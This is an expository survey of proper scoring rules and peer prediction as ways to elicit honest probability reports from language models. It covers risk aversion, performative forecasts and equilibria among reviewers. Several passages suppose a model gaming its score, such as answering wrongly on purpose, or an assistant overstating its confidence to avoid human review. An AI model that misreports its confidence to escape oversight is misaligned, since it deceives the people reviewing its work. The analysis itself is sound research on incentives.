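# Language models as reporters under proper scoring rules and peer prediction

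## Paying for honest reports, and what payment means for a language model

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the observed outcome into a score or a payment. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade weather forecasts, and economists use them in experiments to pay people for stating what they believe. Peer prediction is a family of schemes for questions whose answers nobody will be able to check. These schemes reward a report according to how well it predicts someone else's report. Researchers now apply both ideas to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to measure how confident a model is in an answer or to train it to answer truthfully.

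Paying a forecaster the probability they gave to whatever then happens may seem the obvious way to reward better forecasts, but it rewards exaggeration. Suppose a farmer pays for forecasts of rain this way, so that a report of 0.7 earns 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, an honest report earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.7. A report of q earns this forecaster 0.3 + 0.4q on average, so the payment rises steadily as the report approaches 1. A forecaster whose belief is below 0.5 earns the most by reporting 0. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, finds the same problem in an example with three kinds of weather, where the honest report earns 0.54 and the exaggerated one earns 0.7.

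The quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, repairs this. It deducts the squared distance between the report and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. If the farmer pays 1 minus this deduction, an honest report of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while a report of 1 still earns 0.7. A scoring rule is proper when reporting one's belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper when no other report does as well. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome, rather than the probability itself as the farmer first planned.

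Meteorologists met this problem long ago. Brier (1950), writing at the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out the weather, and so ended up "playing the system". Brier also called this hedging, a term that now usually has the narrower meaning of moving a report away from one's belief to even out the payoff across outcomes. Under the farmer's quadratic payment, an honest report of 0.7 pays 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it does not, while a report of 0.5 pays 0.75 either way. The 0.5 report pays less on average, but some people will accept that for the certainty. Conservatism is the broader term for reports closer to 50% than the belief behind them, whatever the cause.

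The farmer can pay for a rain forecast the next evening, after checking it against ground truth, meaning the observed outcome or the correct answer. Other questions can't be settled this way. Neyman's examples are forecasts of how much the Earth will warm over the twenty-first century, and homework that students mark for one another because the instructor has no time to mark it all. In such cases a report can only be compared with other reports, as in peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. The Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and a forecast of everyone else's answers, and rewards answers that turn out more common than people forecast. These schemes don't use ground truth, even when it exists. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score language models by peer prediction without the correct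 answers, then use those answers to check whether the scheme rewarded the right reports.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, how well it matches the weather, and how useful it is. Honesty is the match with judgement, meaning that the report equals the belief. Calibration and informativeness both concern the match with the weather. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Informativeness is how well the forecasts tell wet days from dry ones. Brier's own data show why calibration is not enough. In a set of ten real forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 0.3 every day would have matched that frequency exactly without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. On Brier's scale, which runs from 0 for perfect to 2 for the worst possible,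 that forecaster scores 0.42, while the real forecasts scored 0.19.

A forecaster can be honest or calibrated without being both. Someone who understands the weather poorly can sincerely give badly calibrated forecasts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker may hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who knows exactly which days will be wet but says 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated but dishonest. Language models might well be calibrated without being honest too. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could become calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

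A score depends only on reports and outcomes, so it cannot measure honesty directly. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, had 590 days of temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City but declined to comment on whether the forecasters had reported their own judgement, because nobody had access to it. A proper rule gives reporters a reason to be honest if they want a good score, because lying lowers the score they can expect. For a language model, this argument depends mostly on whether the score motivates the model.

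### What it can mean to pay a model

Studies of people usually assume that participants prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues point out that any particular assumption about what a language model values is hard to justify, and that paying one credibly is also hard. Researchers now use "paying" a model to mean three different procedures.

The easiest payment to implement is a stated payment, a reward that the prompt describes but the model never receives. In *Artificial Effort*, for example, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave models standard tasks from experimental economics, such as adding numbers or transcribing distorted text. Some versions of the prompt promised money for each correct answer, but none was paid. A stated payment changes only the text that the model responds to, not its weights (the numbers set by training). It could still change the reports. The model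 may have learned from human writing how people behave when money is at stake, it may treat the payment formula as an instruction and calculate which report maximises the payment, or the mention of stakes may make it more careful. We can't tell from a change in the reports which of these happened.

Someone can also compute the score on reports that models have already made, and use it to rank the models, pick one answer out of several, or give some reports more weight in a pooled forecast. If the models never learn of the score, it affects only how their reports are used. Properness still matters, because an improper score can favor models that exaggerate. If a user has ten models forecast the same few hundred days and keeps whichever earns most under the farmer's first payment, a model that rounds all its probabilities to 0 or 1 will tend to beat an otherwise identical model that doesn't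 round. The user is therefore likely to keep a model that exaggerates, even though the payment didn't cause any model to exaggerate.

A training reward is a score used to change a model's weights. Qiu and colleagues have several models answer each question, sort the answers by their peer-prediction score, and pair the best with the worst. They then train a model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable. This incentive works whether or not the model understands it, and its effects carry over into every later conversation. When a model's report differs from its belief, training could bring the report into line with the belief, but it could also have the unintended effect of changing the belief or teaching the model a way of phrasing answers that happens to score well.

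The same formula can serve in more than one of these ways. Qiu and colleagues use their payments both to evaluate models and to train them. They state that the payments act as an incentive when models train on the scores or reason, while answering, about how to maximise them. For a model that does neither, the score is only a measurement. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), several models answer in turn, and each answer earns a score for how much it raises the probability of the group's final answer. That score then sets how much weight the answer gets in further training.

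### What a model's belief could be

We can call a report dishonest only if we have a belief to compare it with. Economists define a person's beliefs through choice. In *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy teaches that someone believes the probability of rain is 0.7 if they are indifferent between getting a prize if it rains and having a 70% chance of the same prize. For a language model, researchers have three candidates for what counts as a belief.

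One measure of a model's belief is the verbal probability, which the model gives when asked. In Keeling and Street's example, the model is asked how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and an answer of 75% is taken at face value. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead has the model choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), without reasoning first. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer 75% one time and 85% the next. Yamin and colleagues warn that training may also have taught it to state distorted probabilities. A more basic problem for studying honesty is that the verbal probability is itself a report. Comparing a paid report with an unpaid one shows an experimenter what the payment changed, but not which report, if either, matches the model's belief.

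The token probability goes one level down. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability and then drawing one. After the question "Will it rain tomorrow?" one can read off the probability of "Yes" before the model has written anything. Keeling and Street object that these are probabilities of words, while a belief concerns the rain. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm, so one would have to add them up. Some probability also goes to words that have nothing to do with the question. Dropping those and rescaling the rest means deciding what to do with "probably" and "perhaps", which do express an attitude. Rewording the question can change all the numbers. So can the temperature T, a setting that the user controls. The model computes a raw score x for each token and turns it into a probability by

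p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T).

The probability of a token depends on the temperature. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3 at a temperature of 1, "Yes" has about 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.60 at 2. Asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers doesn't remove this dependence, since the frequencies approach the token probabilities at whatever temperature the user chose. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary choice, but they still find no good account of why the frequencies should track the model's confidence.

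The remaining candidate is the probability implied by the model's choices. A bet that gains r points if it rains and loses one point if it does not is worth taking when the chance of rain exceeds 1/(r + 1). A model that accepts at r = 4 and refuses at r = 2 is acting as if that chance lay between 20% and 33%. This comes closest to the economists' definition, but the calculation assumes that the model's choices maximize expected points. A refusal might instead reflect a reluctance to bet. Yamin and colleagues make weaker assumptions. They require that choices shift systematically as the stated probability rises, and that, once the stated probability is fixed, the choice carries no further information about the outcome. If it does, the model's decisions depend on information missing from its report.

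Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, combine these measures. For each case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, they give a model sixteen prompts. One asks for a numerical probability, two for a judgement on a five-step scale, and thirteen for a decision. They then test whether one hidden number per case, estimated from some of the answers, predicts the others. The stated probability sets the scale of that number, which limits what the method can show about honesty. If a model understated all its probabilities in the same way, the hidden number would still agree with the stated ones, and the understatement would appear as odd thresholds in the model's decisions.

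Researchers disagree about whether what these methods find should be called "belief". Smolin and Wilder defend the word for the most capable models. They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough, but they grant that a sceptic could accept every prediction and still deny that there is a belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) examines only whether a model's choices in simple problems have enough structure to support a weak, local kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues instead that belief is a particular kind of internal state, and that a model can carry information about the world without having one.

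Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is more concerned with how people use the word "belief". On this account, the word applies most naturally to creatures that can check things for themselves. A person asked whether a pot is full can look inside, then speak and act accordingly, which a plain chatbot cannot do. Shanahan therefore urges caution in using the word for language models, but less caution as systems gain cameras, web access or the ability to run code. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts talk of beliefs as a practical way to predict a model's behavior, but adds that these beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a part.

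The theory behind scoring rules assumes only that some probability governs the reporter's choices, which researchers can test without settling this dispute. If they find no such probability, a scoring rule may still shape what a model writes, but the model has no underlying probability to report honestly.

Another difficulty is deciding whose belief a report should match. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, a single set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with the text they are processing. Two instances that reason differently about the same case may arrive at different probabilities. If an experimenter asks for an unpaid probability in one conversation and a paid report in another, the answers come from two instances, and a gap between the answers need not be a misreport. If the experimenter asks for both in one conversation, the first answer may influence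 the second, so Yamin and colleagues ask for them in separate conversations.

### Reporter, predictor and scorer

So far the model has been the reporter, supplying the probability, label or text that the scheme rewards. It can also be the predictor in a peer-prediction scheme, which reads one respondent's answer to a question and estimates the probability that another respondent gave a particular answer. In the scheme of Qiu and colleagues, the predictors may be far weaker models than the reporters, and a reporter's reward increases with how much its answer helps them predict the other reporters' answers. The model can also be a scorer and grade the reports itself. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) prompts models to mark answers from 1 to 10, to put correctness ahead of eloquence, and not to guess who wrote each answer.

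A scorer has to recognise a good answer, whereas a predictor only has to estimate what other respondents are likely to have said, given the answer in front of it. A model might manage that on questions it could not answer itself. A scorer may be misled by confident prose, while a predictor with bad probabilities will reward the wrong reporters without having judged anyone's answer. One model can be both reporter and predictor, as in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training*, where the model that wrote an answer supplies the probabilities used to score it. Qiu and colleagues also score the predictor, using the logarithmic rule, so it becomes a reporter of probabilities too.

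## Theory: which reporters a proper scoring rule keeps honest

The proof that the quadratic and logarithmic rules reward honesty is short, but it assumes a good deal about the reporter. A reporter who doesn't fit those assumptions can do better by misreporting, even under a strictly proper rule.

### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

Let p be the reporter's belief that it will rain and q the probability they report. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it stays dry, so the reporter expects to earn

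p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise. With a belief of 0.8, an honest report earns 0.84 on average, a report of 0.7 earns 0.83, and a report of 1 earns 0.80.

The average loss from misreporting is the square of the distance between report and belief, so small lies lose very little. A report ten points off loses 0.01, and one a single point off loses 0.0001. If the farmer pays up to $10 per forecast, a forecaster who shifts every report by ten points loses ten cents a day on average. Small lies are also hard to detect from the scores. On days with an 80% chance of rain, a forecaster who says 0.8 beats one who says 0.75 by an average of only 0.0025 a day, and that lead takes about a thousand such days to reach twice its standard error.

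The logarithmic rule pays ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it stays dry, so the reporter expects p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This changes with q at the rate p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal, and negative when q is above p. The honest report is again the best one. The loss from misreporting is now

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

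Under both rules, a small enough misreport barely lowers the expected score, but the logarithmic rule penalizes misreports much more near 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who believes 0.5 and reports 0.4901 loses about 0.0002 in expected score, while someone who believes 0.01 and reports 0.0001, an equally large misreport, loses 0.036. Under the quadratic rule, both lose 0.0001. A reporter who gives rain a probability of 0 gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity if it rains. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule when the difference between a very low probability and an extremely low one matters.

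Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the standard loss for training a model to predict text is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. A model's token probabilities are therefore reports shaped by a proper scoring rule, although they are about the next token rather than an event such as rain.

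### Where proper rules come from

Under the quadratic rule, an honest reporter who believes rain has probability p earns G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) on average. This curve equals 1 at both ends and falls to 0.75 in the middle. A reporter who says 0.7 whatever they believe earns 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it doesn't, so their average payment rises with their belief along a straight line. The line touches the curve at 0.7, where the report is honest, and lies below it everywhere else. At a belief of 0.8, this reporter earns 0.83 on average and an honest one earns 0.84, so misreporting loses 0.01.

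The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that the same construction works in reverse. Draw any strictly convex curve G, meaning one that bends upward everywhere, between 0 and 1. For a report of q, draw the tangent to the curve at q, then pay the height of the tangent at 1 if it rains and its height at 0 if it does not:

payment if it rains = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q), payment if it stays dry = G(q) − qG′(q).

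The resulting rule is strictly proper because a strictly convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch. Apart from technical exceptions, every strictly proper rule comes from such a curve. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove this rigorously in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* and extend it from yes/no events to forecasts of almost any kind. The curve behind the logarithmic rule, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so the rule's penalties there have no limit.

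Some natural measures of accuracy fail this test. The farmer's first payment equaled the probability given to the actual weather, which amounts to deducting the absolute distance between report and outcome instead of its square. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an example in which absolute distance favors the less sensible probabilities. An urn contains a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each color a probability of 0 has a total error of 1 whichever ball comes out, while a person who sensibly gives each color one third has a total error of 4/3.

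Adjusting a proper rule can also make it improper. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the quadratic rule, at least, the gain from misreporting one's beliefs to raise a skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

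### A proper rule as a mixture of bets

Schervish's theorem, from *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), gives another way to see what a proper rule rewards. Levinstein illustrates it with Alice, who loses 2 if she carries an umbrella on a dry day and 3 if she goes without one in the rain, on top of any loss she can't avoid. She should carry the umbrella if she thinks the chance of rain is above 2/5. A scoring rule that uses her report to decide whether she takes the umbrella, and scores her by the resulting loss, is proper because she can't expect to lose less by reporting something other than her belief. It is not strictly proper, because reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both lead her to take the umbrella and so give the same loss.

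Other decisions have other thresholds. A reporter facing a threshold t loses 1 − t if it rains and they reported t or less, and loses t if it stays dry and they reported more than t. Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, every proper rule is a weighted mixture of such bets, and that the rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds has some weight. Equal weights produce the quadratic rule. If it rains, a reporter who said q loses 1 − t at every threshold above q, which adds up to (1 − q)²/2, or half the quadratic deduction. Weights of 1/(t(1 − t)), which grow without limit toward 0 and 1, produce the logarithmic rule.

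The mixture also explains why a small lie lowers the expected score only a little. A reporter who believes 0.8 but says 0.7 makes the wrong decision only at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8, where the wrong decision is slightly worse than the right one. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, it is worse by 0.05 on average.

Levinstein argues that the right scoring rule depends on the decisions a person expects to face. Insurance is worth much more if the chance of a house fire is 0.01 than if it is 0.0001, and the logarithmic rule reflects this difference better than the quadratic rule. But the logarithmic rule also distinguishes one in a million from one in ten million, which few homeowners need to do.

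Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the theorem to compare the probabilities models report with the decisions they make. They ask a model for a probability under the quadratic rule and, separately, for decisions at nine thresholds. If the decisions switch only once, the switching point shows roughly what probability the model acted on. They find that models often report reasonably accurate probabilities but may fail to turn them into the right decisions.

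The choice of rule also affects how hard a reporter works before reporting. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) imagine an expert who must predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can pay for as many practice flips as they like today. Some proper rules give the expert more reason to keep flipping than others. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Hartline, Li and colleagues (2020) find that, for a single quantity, the rule that best motivates an expert to gather information is a yes/no bet. Such a bet reveals only which side of a threshold the expert's belief is on, so the rule that draws the most effort may be a poor way to learn the probability itself.

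### Reporters who dislike risk

The derivations above assume a risk-neutral reporter, one who cares only about the average payment. Suppose instead that the reporter values an amount of money at its square root, so that four times the money is only twice as good. With a belief of 0.8 they now choose q to maximise

0.8 √(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.2 √(1 − q²).

The best report is about 0.74. It pays about 0.93 if it rains and 0.46 if it does not, while an honest report would pay 0.96 or 0.36. The reporter gives up less than half a cent per dollar on average to lose much less on dry days. Someone with a belief of 0.2 would report 0.26 for the same reason, and someone with a belief of 0.5 would still report 0.5.

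Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that risk-averse reporters move their reports toward 0.5 under every proper rule that pays the same for a report of 0.5 whichever outcome occurs. The more risk-averse they are, the further they move. Risk-seeking reporters exaggerate instead. A risk-averse reporter's reports still rise with their beliefs, so the order of their forecasts remains informative even though the numbers are wrong.

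Smaller payments don't necessarily reduce the distortion. If the farmer cuts all payments to a hundredth, each is worth a tenth as much to the square-root reporter, and 0.74 remains the best report. Armantier and Treich show that the same holds for anyone whose aversion to risk, relative to the amount at stake, stays constant. When relative risk aversion rises with the stakes, larger payments increase the distortion, and when it falls, they reduce it. These results assume that reporters judge the payments in isolation, not as additions to their existing wealth.

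The binarized scoring rule is a more reliable solution. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) replaces the varying sum of money with a varying chance of winning a fixed prize. After the outcome, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the report's squared error is smaller than that number. A report of 0.8 wins with probability 0.96 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't, so someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.8 and reports it wins with probability 0.84. The reporter either wins the prize or doesn't, so however they value money, their best strategy is to make winning as likely as possible by reporting their belief.

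This argument requires the reporter to combine their own doubt about the rain with the known odds of the random draw into one overall chance of winning. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, show that the binarized rule can't be guaranteed to work at every scale without this assumption. They also describe what may tempt a reporter who doesn't combine the two properly. Moving a report from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the chance of the prize on a dry day from 99.75% to 99%, but raises it on a rainy day from 9.75% to 19%. The change looks worthwhile to a reporter who forgets how unlikely rain is. Any rule that rewards honesty must have this asymmetry. Some experiments with people have found that reports drift toward 50% under the binarized rule, and others have not.

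Healy and Kagel prefer to give the reporter a list of choices. In row 30, for example, the reporter chooses between a prize if it rains and a 30% chance of the same prize. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 80% bets on rain in the early rows and switches to the lottery around row 80. The experimenter then picks one row at random and carries out the choice made there. A reporter who lies about the switching point gets the option they like less in some rows, so they will report honestly as long as they choose the option they prefer in each row.

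### Reporters with something else at stake

Even the binarized rule fails when the reporter has another stake in the outcome. Suppose the square-root forecaster also sells umbrellas and earns an extra 0.5 whenever it rains. Additional money is then worth more to them on dry days, so they shade their forecast toward dry weather. Without binarization, their best report with a belief of 0.8 falls from about 0.74 to 0.70. A risk-neutral forecaster would ignore the umbrella income because it doesn't depend on the report.

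Side bets can distort reports more. Imagine that the same forecaster, without the umbrella business, has 0.5 to spend and can bet any part of it on rain at even odds. Both the bet and a higher report move money from dry days to rainy days. Raising the report slightly from q loses money on dry days and gains it on rainy ones in the ratio q to 1 − q, while the bet does so at one to one. The forecaster uses whichever method loses less on dry days for the same gain on rainy ones, and so adjusts the report until the two ratios are equal, at q = 0.5. Under these assumptions, everyone with a belief between about 0.50 and 0.60 reports exactly 0.5, and only the size of their bet reveals what they believe. Armantier and Treich prove the general result that the report matches the odds on offer over a range of beliefs.

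Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their rule can't keep a reporter honest if the reporter has a stake in the event it is forecasting. They cite a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can, unless the experimenter knows exactly how the reporter values money. A model can easily have such a stake, for example if it earns points both for correct answers and for stating its confidence in them.

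### When the report has consequences

Under a proper scoring rule, a risk-neutral reporter with outside stakes can be relied on to report honestly only if the report doesn't influence anything else they care about. Scoring-rule theory has assumed no such influence from the start. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which explicitly rules out the forecaster influencing the event.

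The simplest violation occurs when the reporter controls the outcome. If a model answers a question and the quadratic rule scores only its confidence in the answer, it can deliberately answer wrongly, honestly report a confidence of 0 and receive a perfect score.

A public forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, and researchers call such forecasts performative. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a bank run with probability q, and the chance of a run then becomes 0.49 + 0.3q. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 0.7, since 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.7, and its expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.79. A forecast of 0.85 raises the chance of a run to 0.745 and has a higher expected score, 0.799, even though it overstates the risk. A slight overstatement lowers the score very little, because the loss is the square of the small distance between the forecast and the true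 chance, and it pushes the outcome toward certainty, where the quadratic rule gives higher expected scores.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never accurate. They also prove that, for a yes/no event and the quadratic rule, its error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the bank example, this bound is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which equals the gap between the forecast of 0.85 and the actual probability of 0.745. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated influence, the average distance between this forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

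For yes/no events, if the farmer knows a limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a different proper rule that keeps the error as small as desired. But the rule must penalize mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than mistakes at others, so a model trained on it might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

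Honest performative forecasts can still be harmful. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out accurate. The quadratic rule gives 10% and 90% the same score, 0.91, so the AI has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank. They suggest a training procedure that avoids both problems. It holds the outcome probabilities fixed while it improves the forecast, then updates them and repeats. Under suitable conditions this leads to an accurate forecast, and it doesn't reward the AI for choosing one accurate forecast over another.

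A proper scoring rule can also reward dishonesty when someone uses the forecasts to choose an action. Suppose the farmer asks how likely wheat and barley are to succeed, plants whichever has the higher probability, and applies the quadratic rule to the forecast for that crop. A forecaster who believes that wheat has a 60% chance and barley 10% can expect a score of 0.76 by reporting both honestly. If they say 5% for wheat instead, the farmer plants barley and they can expect 0.91, because barley's outcome is more certain. As *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) recounts, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that proper rules can't solve this problem in general if the farmer always takes the action with the best forecast. Later work showed that honest forecasts are possible if the farmer sometimes plants each crop at random. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a different solution, in which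 several forecasters compete and one's gain is another's loss.

The forecaster in the crop example cares only about the score, but many experts also care about the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies an expert who would benefit more from one decision than another, and designs payments to offset that benefit. Because the expected score is nearly flat around the true belief, even a small benefit can outweigh the loss from misreporting. Suppose an assistant's answer goes straight to the user if its stated confidence is at least 0.85, and to a human reviewer otherwise. An assistant that has a belief of 0.8 and prefers to avoid review loses only 0.0025 in expected score by reporting 0.85. If the benefit is instead 0.1 × q, where q is the reported confidence, the best report is five percentage points above the belief. Multiplying the score payments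 by ten reduces that gap to half a point for a risk-neutral reporter.

### What a language model would have to satisfy

A stated payment gives a language model reason to be honest only if all of the following hold.

- The model has a belief and can put it into words.
- It wants the score. A model that cares more about sounding sure, or about giving the answer the user seems to expect, can satisfy that preference at little cost because the payoff is so flat.
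- It expects the payment to arrive as described, or acts as if it does. If it treats the promise as fiction, the promise gives it no reason to change its report.
- It can work out which report pays the most, or has learned this in training. Sun and colleagues tested a related skill by telling GPT-5.5 the probabilities and asking only for the best decision. With a medium amount of reasoning it reliably chose the right one, but without reasoning its choices matched the given probabilities only 87% to 90% of the time.
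- It judges payments by their average. If it dislikes risk, the farmer needs the binarized rule, and the model must then combine its own uncertainty with the odds of the draw.
- Its report doesn't affect the outcome or any decision that it cares about, and it has no outside stake that it would want to hedge.

A training reward doesn't require the model to want the score or expect a payment. Training still needs enough scored examples to distinguish the honest report from nearby ones, and the reward can still teach a model to misreport when its reports influence the outcomes they predict.

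## Theory: rewarding reports that cannot be checked

When a website asks diners whether a restaurant is good, no later outcome shows whether their answers were right. Rewarding diners for agreeing with each other discourages anyone with an unusual experience from reporting it. In an example from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), a customer has a 65% chance of a good experience with a product. Someone who has a bad experience still believes the next customer has a 54% chance of a good one. If the site rewards agreement, this customer does best by claiming to have had a good experience.

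Miller and colleagues' solution, peer prediction, turns each report into a forecast of another customer's report and scores the forecast with a proper rule. The site must know how common good and bad products are and how often each kind satisfies people. In their example, a report of a good experience becomes a 71% forecast that the other customer will report one too, and a report of a bad experience becomes a 54% forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, a dissatisfied customer expects a score of about −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one. Customers don't have to do the calculation, but they must trust it and expect the other customer to be honest. When reports are free text, the forecast can't be calculated from past frequencies, so Qiu and colleagues use a language model to make it.

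### A worked example

Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. A diner has a "high" experience with probability 0.8 if the restaurant is good and 0.2 if it is bad. Any other experience is "low". After a high experience, the chance that the restaurant is good rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the chance that another diner also had a high experience is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a low experience, that chance is 0.32. The website therefore pays the following under the logarithmic rule.

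| Diner's report | Other diner reports high | Other diner reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | ln 0.68 = −0.39 | ln 0.32 = −1.14 |
| Low | ln 0.32 = −1.14 | ln 0.68 = −0.39 |

If the other diner is honest, someone who had a high experience and says so earns 0.68 × (−0.39) + 0.32 × (−1.14) = −0.63 on average, while saying "low" earns −0.90. The same holds, with the labels reversed, after a low experience. Everyone reporting what they observed is therefore a truthful equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by changing their report alone.

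If every diner says "high" regardless of the meal, each earns −0.39, and anyone who switches to "low" earns −1.14. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which reports don't depend on what people observed and, again, no one gains by changing alone. It pays 0.24 more than honesty, because a proper rule rewards accurate forecasts and a diner who always says the same thing is easy to forecast. The website can add a constant to make all the payments positive, but that doesn't change which equilibrium pays more.

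Larger payments don't help either. If the others are honest, a diner who says "high" without paying attention to the meal earns −0.76, or 0.14 less than an honest one. Miller and colleagues note that the site can multiply all payments until this difference outweighs the effort of forming an opinion, but doing so also multiplies the gain from everyone saying "high". They also suggest taking each diner's payment out of another diner's. With at least three diners, the payments then always add up to zero, so the whole group can't gain by colluding. But honesty also earns zero on average, so diners have no reason to prefer it to collusion.

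*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) proves that a scheme of this kind with two possible reports always has between seven and nine equilibria. The restaurant example has nine: honesty, the two constant reports, everyone saying the opposite of what they experienced, and five in which people choose some or all of their reports at random.

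Kong and colleagues make honesty the highest-paying equilibrium in two steps. They first choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than every equilibrium except the two constant ones, in which everyone always gives the same answer. They then fine each reporter whenever all the other reporters agree. A reporter's own answer doesn't affect the fine, so the fine doesn't change anyone's best choice, but it lowers the payments in the constant equilibria. Suppose 31 diners review the restaurant and the fine is 1. If the other 30 are honest, they all agree with probability 0.8³⁰ + 0.2³⁰, or about 0.001, so honesty still earns about −0.63. Always saying "high" now earns −1.39.

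This repair still requires the website to know all the probabilities and to have enough reporters that honest ones rarely all agree. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 are enough in a case where the share of satisfied customers could be anywhere between 50% and 90%. Their proof also assumes that one experience is more common than the other. That assumption fails in the restaurant example, where high and low are equally common. If everyone reports the opposite of their experience, they earn exactly as much as if they were honest.

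### Comparing answers across tasks

A website rarely knows the probabilities in advance. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), researchers have gotten around this by asking people how they expect others to answer or by giving them several similar tasks. Using several tasks also removes the advantage of always giving the same report.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced the idea in 2013 for yes/no reports. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) extended it in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* and called the result correlated agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob both review restaurant A, Alice also reviews B, and Bob also reviews C. Each earns 1 if they agree about A, and loses 1 if Alice's verdict on B matches Bob's verdict on C. Honest diners agree about the same restaurant 68% of the time and about different restaurants 50% of the time,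 so they earn 0.18 on average. If both always say "high", they agree in both comparisons and earn 0. Always saying "high" is still an equilibrium, because Alice can't earn more than 0 on average if Bob's reports don't depend on his meals. But honest reporting now earns them more.

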